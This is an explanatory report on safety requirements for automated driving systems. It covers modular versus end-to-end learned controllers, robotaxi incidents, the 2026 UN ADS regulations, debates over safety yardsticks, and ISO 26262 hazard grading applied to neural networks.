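# Safety requirements for self-driving vehicles and the limits of adversarially robust learned controllers

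## How self-driving software works and how it can fail

An automated driving system (ADS) is the hardware and software that does all the driving while switched on, without a human supervising. Its best-known use is the robotaxi, a car that carries paying passengers with nobody at the wheel. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, leads the US robotaxi business and had passed 200 million driverless miles by August 2026. Its competitors include Tesla, Amazon's Zoox and the start-up Wayve.

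Self-driving vehicles rely heavily on neural networks. A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values, called weights, which engineers set by fitting the function to recorded examples. A neural network that replaces hand-written rules for choosing the steering, braking or path is called a learned controller. Many of the difficulties in approving a learned controller arise because an inspector can read a written rule and judge whether it is right, but cannot do the same with weights.

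On 23 January 2026, a Waymo robotaxi hit a child near her elementary school in Santa Monica, California. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US agency that investigates transport accidents, found in its preliminary inquiry that she had got out of the fifth car in a queue at a junction and crossed quickly between that car and the one ahead (Land Line, *Waymo investigated after hitting pedestrian, passing school bus*, 2026). The robotaxi, travelling at 17 mph, braked and struck her near its front right headlight. She reported minor injuries.

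### One braking decision in a modular system

A modular system splits driving into separate programs, each of which passes its results to the next. *End-to-End Learning vs. Modular Architectures* (Kapse, 2026) lists five: sensing, perception, prediction, planning and control.

The car senses its surroundings with cameras, which capture colour and texture; lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses; and radar, which measures speeds and works through rain, fog and dust (Waymo, *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles*, 2026). At first the child appears only as a small patch of pixels and a few laser returns in the gap between two cars. The perception module groups these into an object, labels it "pedestrian", draws a box around her and estimates her position and speed. Meanwhile, another program locates the car on a map. The prediction module then projects her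 movement over the next several seconds and finds that her path and the car's will meet. The planning module compares braking, swerving and doing both, then outputs a trajectory, which is a path with a speed attached to every point. The control module converts the trajectory into brake pressure. *The Era of End-to-End Autonomy* (Nebot and Berrio Perez, 2026) describes this sequence. At 17 mph the car covers 7.6 metres a second, so each tenth of a second of delay means it travels another three quarters of a metre before braking.

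Engineers like this layout because they can debug it. If the car brakes late, they can check whether the detector missed the child or the planner reacted badly to a correct detection. The weakness is that each stage relies on the output of the one before, so even a faultless planner will drive into a child whom the detector has labelled as a bin bag. Information also gets lost between stages. Kapse points out that a detector typically passes on only a box and a label and drops the rest of the scene. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026), citing the federal road safety regulator, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), reports that the scene in Santa Monica included other children and a crossing guard. A careful human might slow down for them before any child stepped out.

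In older self-driving vehicles, steering and braking followed rules that developers tuned by hand after simulations and road tests. Kuutti, Bowden and colleagues (2019) note in *A Survey of Deep Learning Applications to Autonomous Vehicle Control* that these rules took a long time to tune and transferred poorly to new situations. Traffic keeps producing new situations, so developers could spend years adding rules for rare cases and still not cover them all.

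### The same decision in an end-to-end system

An end-to-end system replaces the line of programs with one trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs driving decisions. In 1989, a small network called ALVINN turned camera images of 30 by 32 pixels into steering commands. Kuutti and colleagues recount that its developer, Pomerleau, trained it on a human driver's steering along 150 metres of road, and that it then steered for up to 22 miles without intervention. The chip maker NVIDIA later did something similar with a network of 250,000 weights, which held its lane through a ten-mile highway test that did not count lane changes or turns.

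Developers now train driving models in two steps, according to Nebot and Berrio Perez. The model first learns to imitate recorded human driving. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries out actions, often in simulation, and receives a numerical reward for good outcomes. This second step focuses on rare and dangerous cases. Imitation alone is flawed because the model's own small errors carry it into positions that recordings of competent drivers do not cover. More data of the same kind may not help. Kuutti and colleagues cite a comparison of four models trained on 2, 10, 50 and 100 hours of driving, in which the 10-hour model did best in most scenarios because much of the larger datasets was near-identical, uneventful driving.

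In the Santa Monica scene, such a system takes in pixels and outputs a braking command, without anyone having to define "pedestrian". The model can use any cue that was correlated with braking in its training data, including the crossing guard. But when it brakes late, there may be no intermediate result that shows where in the processing it failed to register the child.

*Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of the field, treats "end-to-end" as an overloaded term, since many systems called that still have distinct parts, which their developers train together towards the final driving behaviour. Waymo's cars fit that description. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three components: a fast encoder that merges camera, lidar and radar data into objects; a slower vision-language model, built with Google's Gemini, for scenes that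 need interpretation, such as a burning vehicle ahead; and a decoder that predicts what other road users will do and generates the car's trajectory. A separate layer checks each trajectory. According to Nebot and Berrio Perez, Tesla went further in 2024 and replaced the whole chain from camera to actuators with a single network, discarding thousands of lines of hand-written code.

In both companies' cars, the learned part of the software extends from the raw sensor data to at least the proposed path. The remaining written limits in Waymo's design concern physics and traffic law, and Waymo describes even the layer that enforces them as AI-based.

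Developers disagree about how much modular structure self-driving software should keep. Ashok Elluswamy, Tesla's head of AI, has said that modular code was much easier to debug but that "codifying human values was really difficult" (quoted in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla's self-driving systems are more similar than people think*). Srikanth Thirumalai, who runs onboard software at Waymo, told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at the scale on which it operates (*Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving*, 2026). The Axios reporter remarked that this bar also favours the firm with the longest record. Understanding AI argues that both camps exaggerate the difference, since Wayve's diagram of its supposedly undivided model contains a "safety expert sub-system".

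### Automation levels and the operational design domain

*Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (ISO and SAE International, 2021) sorts vehicles' automated features into six levels by how much of the driving they take over, regardless of how their software is designed. Level 0 is no automation. A Level 1 feature handles steering or speed and a Level 2 feature handles both, while a human drives and supervises. From Level 3 upward, the system performs the entire driving task and counts as an ADS. A Level 3 system may still ask a person in the car to take over, and it keeps driving for at least several seconds after the request. If a Level 4 system cannot continue the trip, it must bring the car to a stable, stopped state without human help. This state is the mitigated risk condition ("minimal risk condition" in the taxonomy). A Level 5 system does the same,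 with no limits on where and when it can drive.

The level depends on the role that the designers gave the human, however well or badly the human fills it. Tesla's FSD (Supervised) can drive a whole trip across a city, but the owner must watch the road and stay ready to intervene, so it is a driver support feature and no ADS. Driverless robotaxis are Level 4. (ISO and SAE International list "self-driving" among their deprecated terms, with little effect on anyone's usage.)

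Makers design a Level 4 system for particular roads, weather, speeds and other conditions, which together are called its operational design domain. A domain might be the mapped streets of one city, except during snowstorms. It can later grow or shrink. Waymo withdrew its cars from freeways in November 2026 (Digital Journal, *Waymo pulls self-driving cars from US freeways after California ban*, 2026). School districts in Austin and Atlanta have asked the company not to offer rides during pick-up and drop-off hours, which would also shrink the domain. For any one vehicle, "all circumstances" can therefore mean all circumstances inside its domain. The system must then recognise the domain's boundary, which can be difficult. Waymo had to issue a recall after several robotaxis drove into flooded streets (Engadget, *Robotaxis aren't always a smooth ride*).

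### Three ways to fail at one crossing

Take the gap between the queuing cars again, and suppose that the robotaxi does not brake in time.

A component may fail, as when the lidar loses power or a radar unit stops detecting objects reliably. Engineers have long experience with such faults. They fit spare sensors, a second power supply and self-tests that detect the loss, after which the ADS starts bringing the vehicle to the mitigated risk condition. Stopping can also create hazards, as in Wuhan, where a malfunction left at least 100 robotaxis standing in the middle of the road.

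The system may also be inadequate for the scene even though nothing has broken. Every sensor works, every program runs as written and the vehicle passes its self-tests throughout, but the detector gives the half-hidden child a low score for several frames because its training data held few children emerging from between cars. This weakness is called a functional insufficiency, and the queue, the gap and the child's pace together form the triggering condition that turns it into hazardous behaviour.

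In October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco threw a woman into the path of a robotaxi operated by Cruise, then General Motors' self-driving company. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that the car ran over her, stopped, and failed to detect her underneath. It then pulled over, as it was programmed to do after a collision, and dragged her 20 feet. Failures can also arise outside the neural network. In Austin on 12 January 2026, a Waymo car stopped for a school bus and sent its remote staff a query about whether the bus's signals were on. An agent in Michigan answered no, and the car drove past the extended stop arms, according to NTSB findings reported by Land Line.

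The remaining possibility is an adversarial input, a sensor input or traffic situation that someone has chosen to make a learned system fail. This did not happen in Santa Monica, but one could imagine someone sticking a printed pattern to the door of the last car in the queue, designed to make the detector score the child beside the car as background. As with an ordinary insufficiency, every part works, but here a person has deliberately searched for the triggering condition and put it where it will do harm.

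The real crash may involve none of these. Blad quotes Waymo's statement that the car had slowed to under 6 mph at contact and that an attentive human would have hit the child at about 14 mph, according to the company's own peer-reviewed model. If so, the software may have done nearly all that braking could do. A car braking from 17 mph at 8 metres per second squared, a hard stop on a dry road, needs 3.6 metres once the brakes grip, and no controller can shorten that. But the car could have been going slower before it braked, and NHTSA's investigation covers this as part of how the car was intended to behave near schools at drop-off time. The two agencies' accounts also differ on where the child came from (NHTSA says she ran out from behind a double-parked SUV), which affects what a careful driver should have expected.

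### Why a small chosen change can outdo a large random one

A network receives a camera image as a list of perhaps a million brightness values, each between 0 and 255. For small changes to a given image, the network behaves roughly like a weighted sum, in which each value pushes the score for "pedestrian" slightly up or down. In a simplified example, raising any value by one changes the score by one point, up for half of the values and down for the other half, and the child's score is 100,000 points above the detection threshold.

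If random noise moves every value ten steps up or down, most of the effects on the score cancel out. The sum of *n* random changes typically grows only with the square root of *n*, so the score shifts by about 10 × √1,000,000 = 10,000 points, a tenth of the shift needed to make the software miss her. An attacker who knows how each value affects the score can instead darken by one step every value that raises it and brighten by one step every value that lowers it. All these changes lower the score, so it drops by a million points. That is a hundred times the shift from random noise, with a tenth of the change to each value. Changing just over a tenth of the image this way would have been enough to make the software miss her.

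An attacker who has a copy of the network needs no great skill to find the directions. Training already calculates how the error changes with each weight, and extending the same calculation to the input shows how the error changes with each pixel. Ordinary training does little to remove the weakness, because a pattern matched so exactly to the weights almost never appears on a road by chance.

Real networks are less regular than this sum, and an attacker on the street can use paint and stickers but can't control individual pixels. Experiments are needed to show how much this limits the attacker. In 2019, Kuutti and colleagues cited printed images and 3D-printed objects that had fooled image classifiers, as well as altered images whose changes people did not notice.

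Robustness against chance and robustness against an opponent are therefore different properties. With enough representative driving, an engineer can estimate how often rain on the lens, glare or sensor noise occurs and how often the system fails when it does. An opponent picks the worst input he can produce and can reuse it on every car that runs the same software. A million miles without incident are no evidence of how the system will respond to a sticker that nobody has printed yet. Robustness against an opponent also doesn't guarantee robustness against chance. A network that withstands every one-step change to its pixels may still fail in fog, which alters them by far more. In *Toward explainable, robust and fair AI in automated and autonomous vehicles*, a report on a workshop at the European Commission's research centre, Kriston, Hamon and colleagues (2023) list adversarial attacks and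 naturally occurring perturbations separately when they call for ways to certify vehicles against each.

### The demand for flawlessness

Engadget cites a finding by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety that Waymo's cars were in roughly 65 percent fewer crashes than human drivers in the previous year. In the opinion piece *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules*, Tsipursky (2026) allows that a robotaxi may be safer on an average road under normal conditions, but asks what it will do when things get unruly. A popular demand goes further and requires the software to work flawlessly under all circumstances.

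No test programme could show that directly. Kriston and colleagues consider the variations of traffic unlimited and beyond the reach of testing. They add that the situations a machine fails in can be very different from those a human fails in, so a test based on what people find hard may miss them. Legislators and standards bodies have written their own requirements, which do not use the word "flawless". An engineer or assessor deciding whether a learned driving system may go on the road needs to know what those requirements are and whether anyone can show that a learned controller meets them.

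## What the law requires instead of flawlessness

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body where governments agree on vehicle standards, adopted the first worldwide rules for automated driving systems (ADSs). The rules come in two versions with the same technical requirements, UN Regulation No. 185 and Global Technical Regulation No. 26. Both require a manufacturer to show that its system is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver, not that it drives flawlessly. The manufacturer must also show that the system is free of unreasonable risk, which means risk that is unacceptable by society's current standards.

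The rules come in two versions because countries take part under two treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the EU, Japan and South Korea apply UN Regulations under a 1958 agreement. These regulations bind every member that applies them, and members accept each other's approvals. The US, China and Canada take part through a 1998 agreement, under which a global technical regulation is a template that each government may choose to write into its own law. The session record in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) shows that China, the EU, Russia and the US voted for the template, while Albania, Azerbaijan and Tunisia abstained.

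Regulation No. 185 will enter into force in late January 2027 at the earliest. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* estimated that this would take about a month, but a notice that the United Nations (2026) sent to the treaty's members on 30 July 2026 gives them six months to object. The regulation is adopted unless more than a fifth of them do, and it takes effect on the day of adoption. Until then it is formally a draft (ECE/TRANS/WP.29/2026/137). The global technical regulation entered the UN's registry on the day of the vote, but it does not bind manufacturers until a country turns it into domestic law.

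### What a manufacturer has to show

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's commentary on the January 2026 draft of the template, quotes one of the general requirements, that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If another driver causes a collision that the ADS cannot avoid, the draft only requires the system to aim to make it less severe. Sidley also points out that the draft contains no quantitative performance requirements, such as a maximum number of crashes per million miles or a distance at which the system must detect a pedestrian.

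Instead, the manufacturer has to construct its own argument and document it. Sidley's commentary and the summary in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) show that it must provide:

- a description of the operational design domain, including the other traffic expected in it;
- a safety management system, meaning the company's procedures for keeping the product safe from development through to use on the road, with regular internal and independent audits;
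- a safety case, which is a structured set of claims about the system's safety with arguments and evidence for them;
- results from simulation, test tracks and public roads, along with grounds for trusting the simulator;
- a data recorder in the vehicle, and the information that an investigator needs to interpret its output;
- procedures for monitoring the vehicles after release and reporting safety-relevant events.

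Suppose a robotaxi company claims that its car protects pedestrians who step out from between queuing vehicles. The company might argue that the car slows down whenever vehicles hide the kerb, and that it can stop in time from the lower speed. It might offer as evidence 10,000 simulated crossings, fifty runs at a dummy on a test track, and recordings of real encounters. The authority then examines whether these scenarios cover reasonably foreseeable conditions. It may order demonstrations, audits or further tests before it decides.

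This leaves a great deal to the authority's judgement, and under the 1958 agreement one authority's approval can put a vehicle on the roads of many countries. GlobalAutoRegs records that, during the drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the powers of authorities also covered countries that receive an approval from elsewhere. The UK's representative replied that it covered only the authority that grants the approval. A shared interpretation of the rules would make it harder for one lenient authority to set the standard for everybody. However, the document meant to supply that interpretation may be adopted in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so the regulation may apply for some weeks without it.

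Even the definition of "other road user" is still under discussion. In May 2026, the advocacy group Sentient Futures proposed including animals in it. The draft already described animal behaviour in as much detail as the behaviour of pedestrians and cyclists, but some experts wondered whether the change would require an ADS to respond to insects. The experts agreed to return to the issue (minutes on GlobalAutoRegs).

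### Approval by an authority or certification by the maker

Before selling a type of vehicle in the EU, a manufacturer must show an authority that it meets the rules and get the authority's permission, called type approval. The EU already has its own rules for approving ADSs. According to their text on EUR-Lex, these systems are so complex that performance requirements and tests must be supplemented with documents demonstrating that the system is free of unreasonable safety risks "in the relevant scenarios and during the ADS lifetime". Inside Global Tech expected the EU to bring the UN Regulation into this framework shortly after the vote.

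In the UK, an authority first approves the vehicle on technical grounds, and the government then authorises it as self-driving. In a report published by the Scottish Law Commission and others, the law commissions that designed this system proposed approving the whole vehicle rather than the ADS alone. In October 2026, the UK nevertheless circulated a UN paper on approving an ADS as a separate unit, as authorities already do with tyres and lights. This would suit a company that supplies driving software to several carmakers, since one audit could cover many models. The risks listed in the paper are that the supplier might withhold information from the carmaker and that it could become unclear who is legally responsible (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026).

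In the US, no federal authority approves a vehicle before sale. The manufacturer certifies that the vehicle meets the Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards, which by law must be specific and objective. None of them covers how well an ADS drives. A company that installs its system in an otherwise ordinary car therefore needs no federal finding that the software is safe, though a state may require a permit. Zoox did need federal permission, because its robotaxi has no steering wheel or pedals and some of the standards were written for vehicles with a human at the controls. In August 2025 NHTSA granted it an exemption for demonstration on public roads. Such an exemption mainly deals with missing equipment, so it is weak evidence about the learned controller's safety.

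The US statute under which NHTSA orders recalls also uses the phrase "unreasonable risk". In Europe, the manufacturer has to show before sale that its system poses no such risk, whereas in the US the agency has to show after sale that it does.

The template is unlikely to change this soon. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) says treaty members are expected to start incorporating the text or explain in writing why they cannot. But Sidley thinks the US "almost certainly will not" copy it into its regulations. On 31 July 2026, NHTSA opened a consultation on new ADS guidance, with possible chapters on safety cases and the competencies a system should have. The guidance will be voluntary, however, and GlobalAutoRegs reports that comments are open until 31 July 2027.

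According to GlobalAutoRegs, China's mandatory national standard for Level 3 and Level 4 systems, GB 44721:2026, applies to new types of vehicle from 1 July 2027 and to all types a year later. China's representative told the UN drafters that the standard builds on their text and adds more detailed provisions.

### A crash that a careful driver could not avoid

UN Regulation No. 157, an older rule adopted in 2021, separates the crashes that a system must avoid from those that it need not. It covers Level 3 systems that keep a car in its lane on motorways, and forbids them to cause "any collisions that are reasonably foreseeable and preventable" (text reproduced by Lexploria). *Driver models for the definition of safety requirements of automated vehicles* describes the two driver models that the regulation contains for deciding which collisions are preventable.

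One of them represents a competent and careful human with fixed reaction times. This driver notices a cut-in once the other car has moved 37.5 centimetres from the middle of its lane. The driver then takes 0.4 seconds to judge the risk and another 0.75 seconds to start braking. The braking increases over 0.6 seconds to 0.774 g, or about 7.6 metres per second squared.

Suppose the driver is travelling at 60 km/h when another car cuts in ahead at a steady 40 km/h. The gap closes at 20 km/h, or 5.56 metres a second. In the 1.15 seconds before the driver's brakes act, it shrinks by 5.56 × 1.15 = 6.4 metres. While the braking builds up, the gap shrinks by another 2.9 metres and the closing speed falls to 3.3 metres a second. At full braking, the gap shrinks by 3.3² ÷ (2 × 7.6) = 0.7 metres more before the driver matches the other car's speed.

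These distances add up to 10 metres. If the gap is smaller than that when the driver notices the cut-in, he hits the other car, and the collision counts as unpreventable under this model. With a gap of 9 metres, he is going about 14 km/h faster than the other car when he hits it. With a gap of 6 metres, he hits it before his brakes take effect.

A computer can react faster. If it started braking 0.2 seconds after the same cue, it would need only 4.7 metres, so a rule based on the model alone would permit crashes that a machine could avoid. The regulation's main text partly corrects for this with a separate formula for cut-ins, which assumes a delay of 0.35 seconds and braking at 6 metres per second squared. At the speeds in the example, the system must avoid the collision if the other car's sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds and the gap is more than about 4.5 metres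 when that car's front wheel is 30 centimetres over the lane marking.

The reaction-time model also leaves out anticipation. A careful driver who saw the other car's indicator, or a stationary lorry in front of it, might have dropped back before the cut-in began. *Analysis of draft EU ADS Performance Requirements* (2021) reprints a draft rule that required the ADS to leave enough space to avoid a collision with the vehicle in front, and to readjust when a car cutting in reduced that space.

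Regulation No. 185 does not appear to prescribe a driver model of this kind. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises proposed guidance that treats the careful driver as a general concept for comparison. Under this proposal, a manufacturer may simulate a reference driver, assess the system's behaviour in another way or combine several methods. No method has priority, but the manufacturer should explain its choice and allow for national differences. The choice can affect the verdict. In the cut-in example, each tenth of a second of assumed reaction time moves the boundary by 56 centimetres.

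Waymo made a comparison of this sort when it estimated that its car hit the child in Santa Monica more slowly than an attentive human driver would have. The estimate would settle the legal question only if a competent and careful driver would also have been travelling at 17 mph outside a school at drop-off time.

### The dispute over the yardstick

Before the UK legislated, its law commissions consulted on three possible standards. An ADS would have to be as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some respondents thought all three were too low.

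The companies behind a white paper published by BMW Group want to show a "positive risk balance", meaning that automated driving does less harm overall than average human driving. The case for this standard is that it saves the most lives soonest. If a country had 40,000 road deaths a year, roughly the US toll, and ADSs 20 percent safer than the average driver could take over a tenth of the driving, each year spent waiting for better ones would mean 40,000 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 800 avoidable deaths. Statisticians can also measure an average, although for deaths this takes an enormous amount of driving.

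The average is a low standard, however. Philip Koopman, a specialist in self-driving vehicle safety at Carnegie Mellon University, testified to the US Congress that the US figures include drunk and distracted drivers, people without seat belts, and vehicles too old to have modern safety features (Koopman, 2023). An ADS could beat that average and still be more dangerous than the sober driver in a new car whom it replaces.

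One argument for holding an ADS to the standard of a careful driver in each situation is that road users owe one another care. In court, twenty years of good driving do not excuse a motorist who carelessly runs over a child. A person injured by a robotaxi has the same claim to careful treatment, however many crashes the fleet has prevented elsewhere. Assessors can also apply this standard before release, one scene at a time.

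The weakness of the "competent and careful driver" standard is that the driver is hypothetical. Engineers have to define how such a driver would behave, and they can do so in different ways. Applied strictly to every scene, the standard would also reject a system that prevents a hundred crashes but causes one that a careful person would have avoided, which is hard to defend to the people that system would have kept from crashing.

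Another view is that an ADS should not introduce new kinds of harm or shift existing harm onto other people. On his blog, Safe Autonomy, Koopman argues that an ADS must be safe on average, must not transfer risk to vulnerable groups, and must not drive negligently. Average safety can improve even while risk shifts to a vulnerable group. For example, suppose that over some distance human drivers kill eight vehicle occupants and two pedestrians, while ADSs kill four of each. Total deaths fall from ten to eight, but pedestrian deaths double.

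The Cruise crash in San Francisco shows why people worry about new harms. Most human drivers who had just run over a woman would have looked for her before moving the car. Since every car in a fleet runs the same software, a strange failure can also recur in other cars before anyone understands it. But a complete ban on new harms would rule out most inventions. Airbags have killed people in a way that no earlier car could, and regulators still require them because they save far more people than they kill.

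The UN rules use the careful driver as a yardstick, but they don't fully settle the dispute. The proposed guidance lets manufacturers use data on populations of drivers if they select and interpret it properly, so they can still argue from averages in the safety case. The requirement of no unreasonable risk may also give an authority grounds to refuse a system with a good average but one intolerable failure. The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 combines two of the yardsticks by aiming for vehicles that are at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and that make roads safer overall. The Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* is a consultation on the principles that will put these aims into practice, including which behaviours count as careful and competent.

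Whether a learned controller passes can depend on the safety standard. The imagined sticker on a car door makes a detector miss the child beside it. If such stickers are rare, they hardly affect average safety, so the system can pass a standard based on averages. It fails a scene-by-scene comparison with a careful human, who would have seen the child. It also fails a standard that rules out new kinds of harm, because no such sticker would stop a person from seeing the child.

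### End-to-end systems under technology-neutral rules

In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Siddartha Khastgir, who leads the university's research on safe autonomy, praises the rules as technology neutral. They apply to an ADS whether its makers wrote the driving rules by hand or trained a single network. This is useful because the UN group began its work in 2019, and detailed requirements for the separate perception and planning programs of that time would have suited many 2026 systems poorly. But a technology-neutral requirement can still be much harder to meet with one design than with another.

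Japan raised this problem at the group's meeting in Sydney in October 2026, in a paper on end-to-end systems that consist of a single AI model. According to GlobalAutoRegs' summary, Japan says these systems respond flexibly to traffic and cost less to deploy because they depend less on high-definition maps. Japan is also concerned about their "black-box nature", because outsiders have little insight into how the model reaches a decision, its behaviour is difficult to reproduce, and investigators may struggle to find the root cause of an accident.

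These concerns affect what the manufacturer must submit. The maker of a modular system can support a claim about half-hidden pedestrians by testing the detector, the prediction module and the planner separately, whereas the maker of an undivided network may only be able to test the whole car's behaviour, and must then argue that the tested scenes represent the untested ones. If the same scene can produce different behaviour on a second run, one successful demonstration to an authority proves less. After a crash, the data recorder may show that the car braked 0.8 seconds too late without revealing why. The developer can retrain the model and replay that scene, but without knowing the cause, it will struggle to show that the fault is gone from similar scenes.

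Any special requirements would need a careful definition of the systems they cover. Tesla's single network seems to fit Japan's description, while Waymo's system of several components fits it less well. If the definition covered only systems with exactly one model, a developer could avoid the requirements by adding a token second model. The difficulties that Japan lists would remain, because they come from the learned parts, however many there are.

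Japan has so far proposed identifying the issues, discussing whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements, and then considering amendments. The Netherlands has suggested to a separate UN group on AI that regulators audit how companies develop their models instead of testing each product. The drafting group has a mandate for three more years, and end-to-end systems are only one item on its list. A UK paper for the same meeting identifies requirements in Regulation No. 185 that have no matching assessment provisions, and assessment provisions that have no matching requirements. In *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, the FIA, the international federation of motoring organisations, describes the rules as the beginning of an evolving framework and not a "definitive validation" of the technology.

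Until any amendments are made, end-to-end systems are subject to the same general rules as all others. The manufacturer has to work out for itself what a learned component must do in each hazardous scene and what evidence would convince an assessor that it does so.

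## Turning hazards into requirements for a learned component

Engineers use three international standards, usually in the same order, to work out what each sensor, computer and program in an ADS must do. ISO 26262 covers harm from faults, and ISO 21448 covers harm from functional insufficiencies, where the system falls short even though nothing has broken. ISO/PAS 8800 adapts both to machine learning. Suppose the hazard is that a robotaxi does not brake for a pedestrian in a city street.

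### Grading the hazard under ISO 26262

ISO 26262 starts with the failure as it appears from outside the vehicle, before anyone asks which part caused it. Engineers place the failure in a driving situation and rate it on three scales, which Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), in *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, set out:

- severity, from S0 (no injuries) to S3 (life-threatening injuries that the victim may not survive);
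- exposure, from E1 (very low probability) to E4 (high probability);
- controllability, from C0 (controllable in general) to C3 (difficult or impossible to control).

A car that hits a pedestrian at 30 mph can easily kill them, so severity is S3. Exposure means how often the car is in a situation where the failure would hurt someone, regardless of how often the failure occurs. A city robotaxi meets pedestrians on nearly every trip, so exposure is E4. Controllability is C3 because nobody is at the wheel.

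A table in the standard converts these ratings into an automotive safety integrity level (ASIL), a grade from A to D that sets how rigorously developers must meet a safety requirement. The missed pedestrian gets D, the highest. If the three class numbers add up to ten, the grade is D. A sum of nine gives C, eight gives B and seven gives A. A lower sum gets the label QM, for quality management, which means ordinary quality procedures are enough.

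The same software failure can therefore get different grades in different vehicles. If a supervising driver could normally brake in time (C2), the grade would drop to C. A delivery robot too slow to cause more than moderate injuries (S1) would get B, even with nobody supervising it.

The engineers then write a safety goal, for example that the car must brake in time for any pedestrian in its path. The goal and the requirements they derive from it for sensors, computers and software all carry the ASIL. Pavlitska, Gerking and Zöllner (2026), in *Towards a Systematic Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations*, applied this analysis to neural perception in vehicles of Level 3 and above. For objects that a network misses in unfamiliar conditions, their safety goal is reliable detection in "diverse and previously unseen driving scenarios". The goal is sensible, but engineers could never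 finish testing whether a network meets it.

### Controllability with nobody driving

*Re-imagining ISO 26262 in the Age of Autonomous Vehicles* (Shinde, Hajieghrary and colleagues, 2026) concludes that controllability cannot apply directly at Levels 4 and 5 because it depends on "the timely reactions of the driver". A cautious workaround is to rate every driverless hazard C3, but the scale then no longer distinguishes between a failure that leaves the car five seconds to recover and one that leaves it none.

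Without a driver, the learned components also have to meet stricter requirements. *Safety Integrity Framework for Automated Driving* (Werling, Faller et al., 2025) describes how BMW developed its first Level 3 system and contrasts it with a lane-keeping aid. Even a driver with both hands on the wheel cannot control a violent swerve, so preventing one is an ASIL D requirement. A simple limit on steering force can meet it without perception software. The driver corrects gentler errors, so the developer might accept one failure to keep the lane every 1,000 hours and demonstrate that rate in road tests. But no simple limit can make a robotaxi brake for a pedestrian, and nobody will correct it if it doesn't, so the components that detect pedestrians and respond to them must meet the full requirement.

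Shinde and colleagues, three of whom work for the driverless-truck developer Torc Robotics, propose two measures to supplement controllability. "Transferability" is the car's ability to hand control from its main system to a fallback and reach a safe state before a fault leads to harm. Engineers would inject faults, record how quickly the fallback starts and where the car stops, and compare the results with the design specification. A car designed to pull over may be unable to if the hard shoulder is blocked. "Predictability" is how well other road users can anticipate the car's next move before they must commit to their own.

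Transferability helps when a lidar loses power, because the car can detect the loss and trigger the fallback. It helps little if the car fails to detect a pedestrian, since nothing then triggers the fallback. Predictability may help an adult who sees that the car is not slowing and steps back, but a child coming out from between queuing cars has hardly any time to judge the approaching car's speed. C3 therefore remains the right rating for this hazard.

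### Failure rates for hardware, methods for software

For ASIL D, the 2018 edition of ISO 26262 suggests that random hardware failures should violate the safety goal less than 10⁻⁸ times per hour. The chip maker Infineon lists this target and a weaker one of 10⁻⁷ for grades B and C. *Calculating Probability Metric for Random Hardware Failures (PMHF)* (2018) explains that the figure is an average over the product's operational lifetime. At one such failure per 100 million hours, a fleet of 5,000 robotaxis, each running 5,000 hours a year, would have one every four years.

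Engineers can calculate such a rate because chips, connectors and solder joints fail at rates known from tests and past use. They combine these rates according to how the parts depend on one another. ASIL D also sets a target that single faults leading directly to the hazard make up no more than 1 percent of the safety-related hardware's failure rate.

Software has no target for failures per hour, because its failures are systematic. Tudoor's *ISO 26262-Compliant Safety Analysis Methods* defines these as failures with a definite cause that only a change to the design, the manufacturing process or something similar can eliminate. Suppose a programmer has confused metres with feet in the code that handles pedestrians on slopes. The car will misjudge the distance on every slope but not on flat ground, so its hourly failure rate depends on how hilly the city is. Once developers know enough to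 estimate that rate, they can correct the mistake.

*In Compliance Magazine* explains that ISO 26262 counters systematic failures through the development process. According to *Practical Solutions for Machine Learning Safety in Autonomous Vehicles* (Mohseni, Pitale and colleagues, 2020), developers must trace every requirement through the design to the code and the tests. They also measure coverage, or how much of the code their tests run. For the rule "if the object is a pedestrian and is closer than the stopping distance, brake", statement coverage requires the tests to run each line, and branch coverage requires one test in which the car brakes and one in which it doesn't. The strictest form requires tests showing that each of the two conditions can change the outcome on its own.

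### The specification problem

A tester checks a program's behaviour against its specification. Nobody can write down what every pedestrian looks like in pixels, so developers supply labelled examples instead, and this training data becomes the specification. Mohseni and colleagues warn that the network may then learn something other than what its designers intended. If the data contains no one carrying a large mirror across a road, it doesn't specify what the detector should do with such a person.

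Engineers can still specify the result. Werling and colleagues give the example of a requirement to detect a pedestrian within 50 metres and locate her to within one metre. But they point out that no current perception system meets such a requirement "with probability 1", and that intensive testing will always find violations. ISO 26262 expects developers to resolve every error they find, and with a pedestrian detector they would never finish doing so.

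Code coverage is also much less informative for a neural network. The network's code is a fairly short program that multiplies and adds numbers in each layer. A single photograph of an empty car park runs nearly every line, so a test set could reach full statement coverage without containing one pedestrian. A good detector differs from a useless one in its weights, which code coverage does not measure. Researchers have proposed measuring how many of the network's neurons the tests activate, but an active neuron can contribute to a wrong answer as easily as to a right one.

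When the detector misses a child, the low score comes from a very large number of weights, most of which also help to detect other things, so there is no single faulty line to correct. Developers usually add similar scenes to the training data and retrain, which can change all the weights at once. All the earlier test results then come from a different network, whereas an engineer who corrects one function in ordinary software can concentrate the retesting on the parts that use it.

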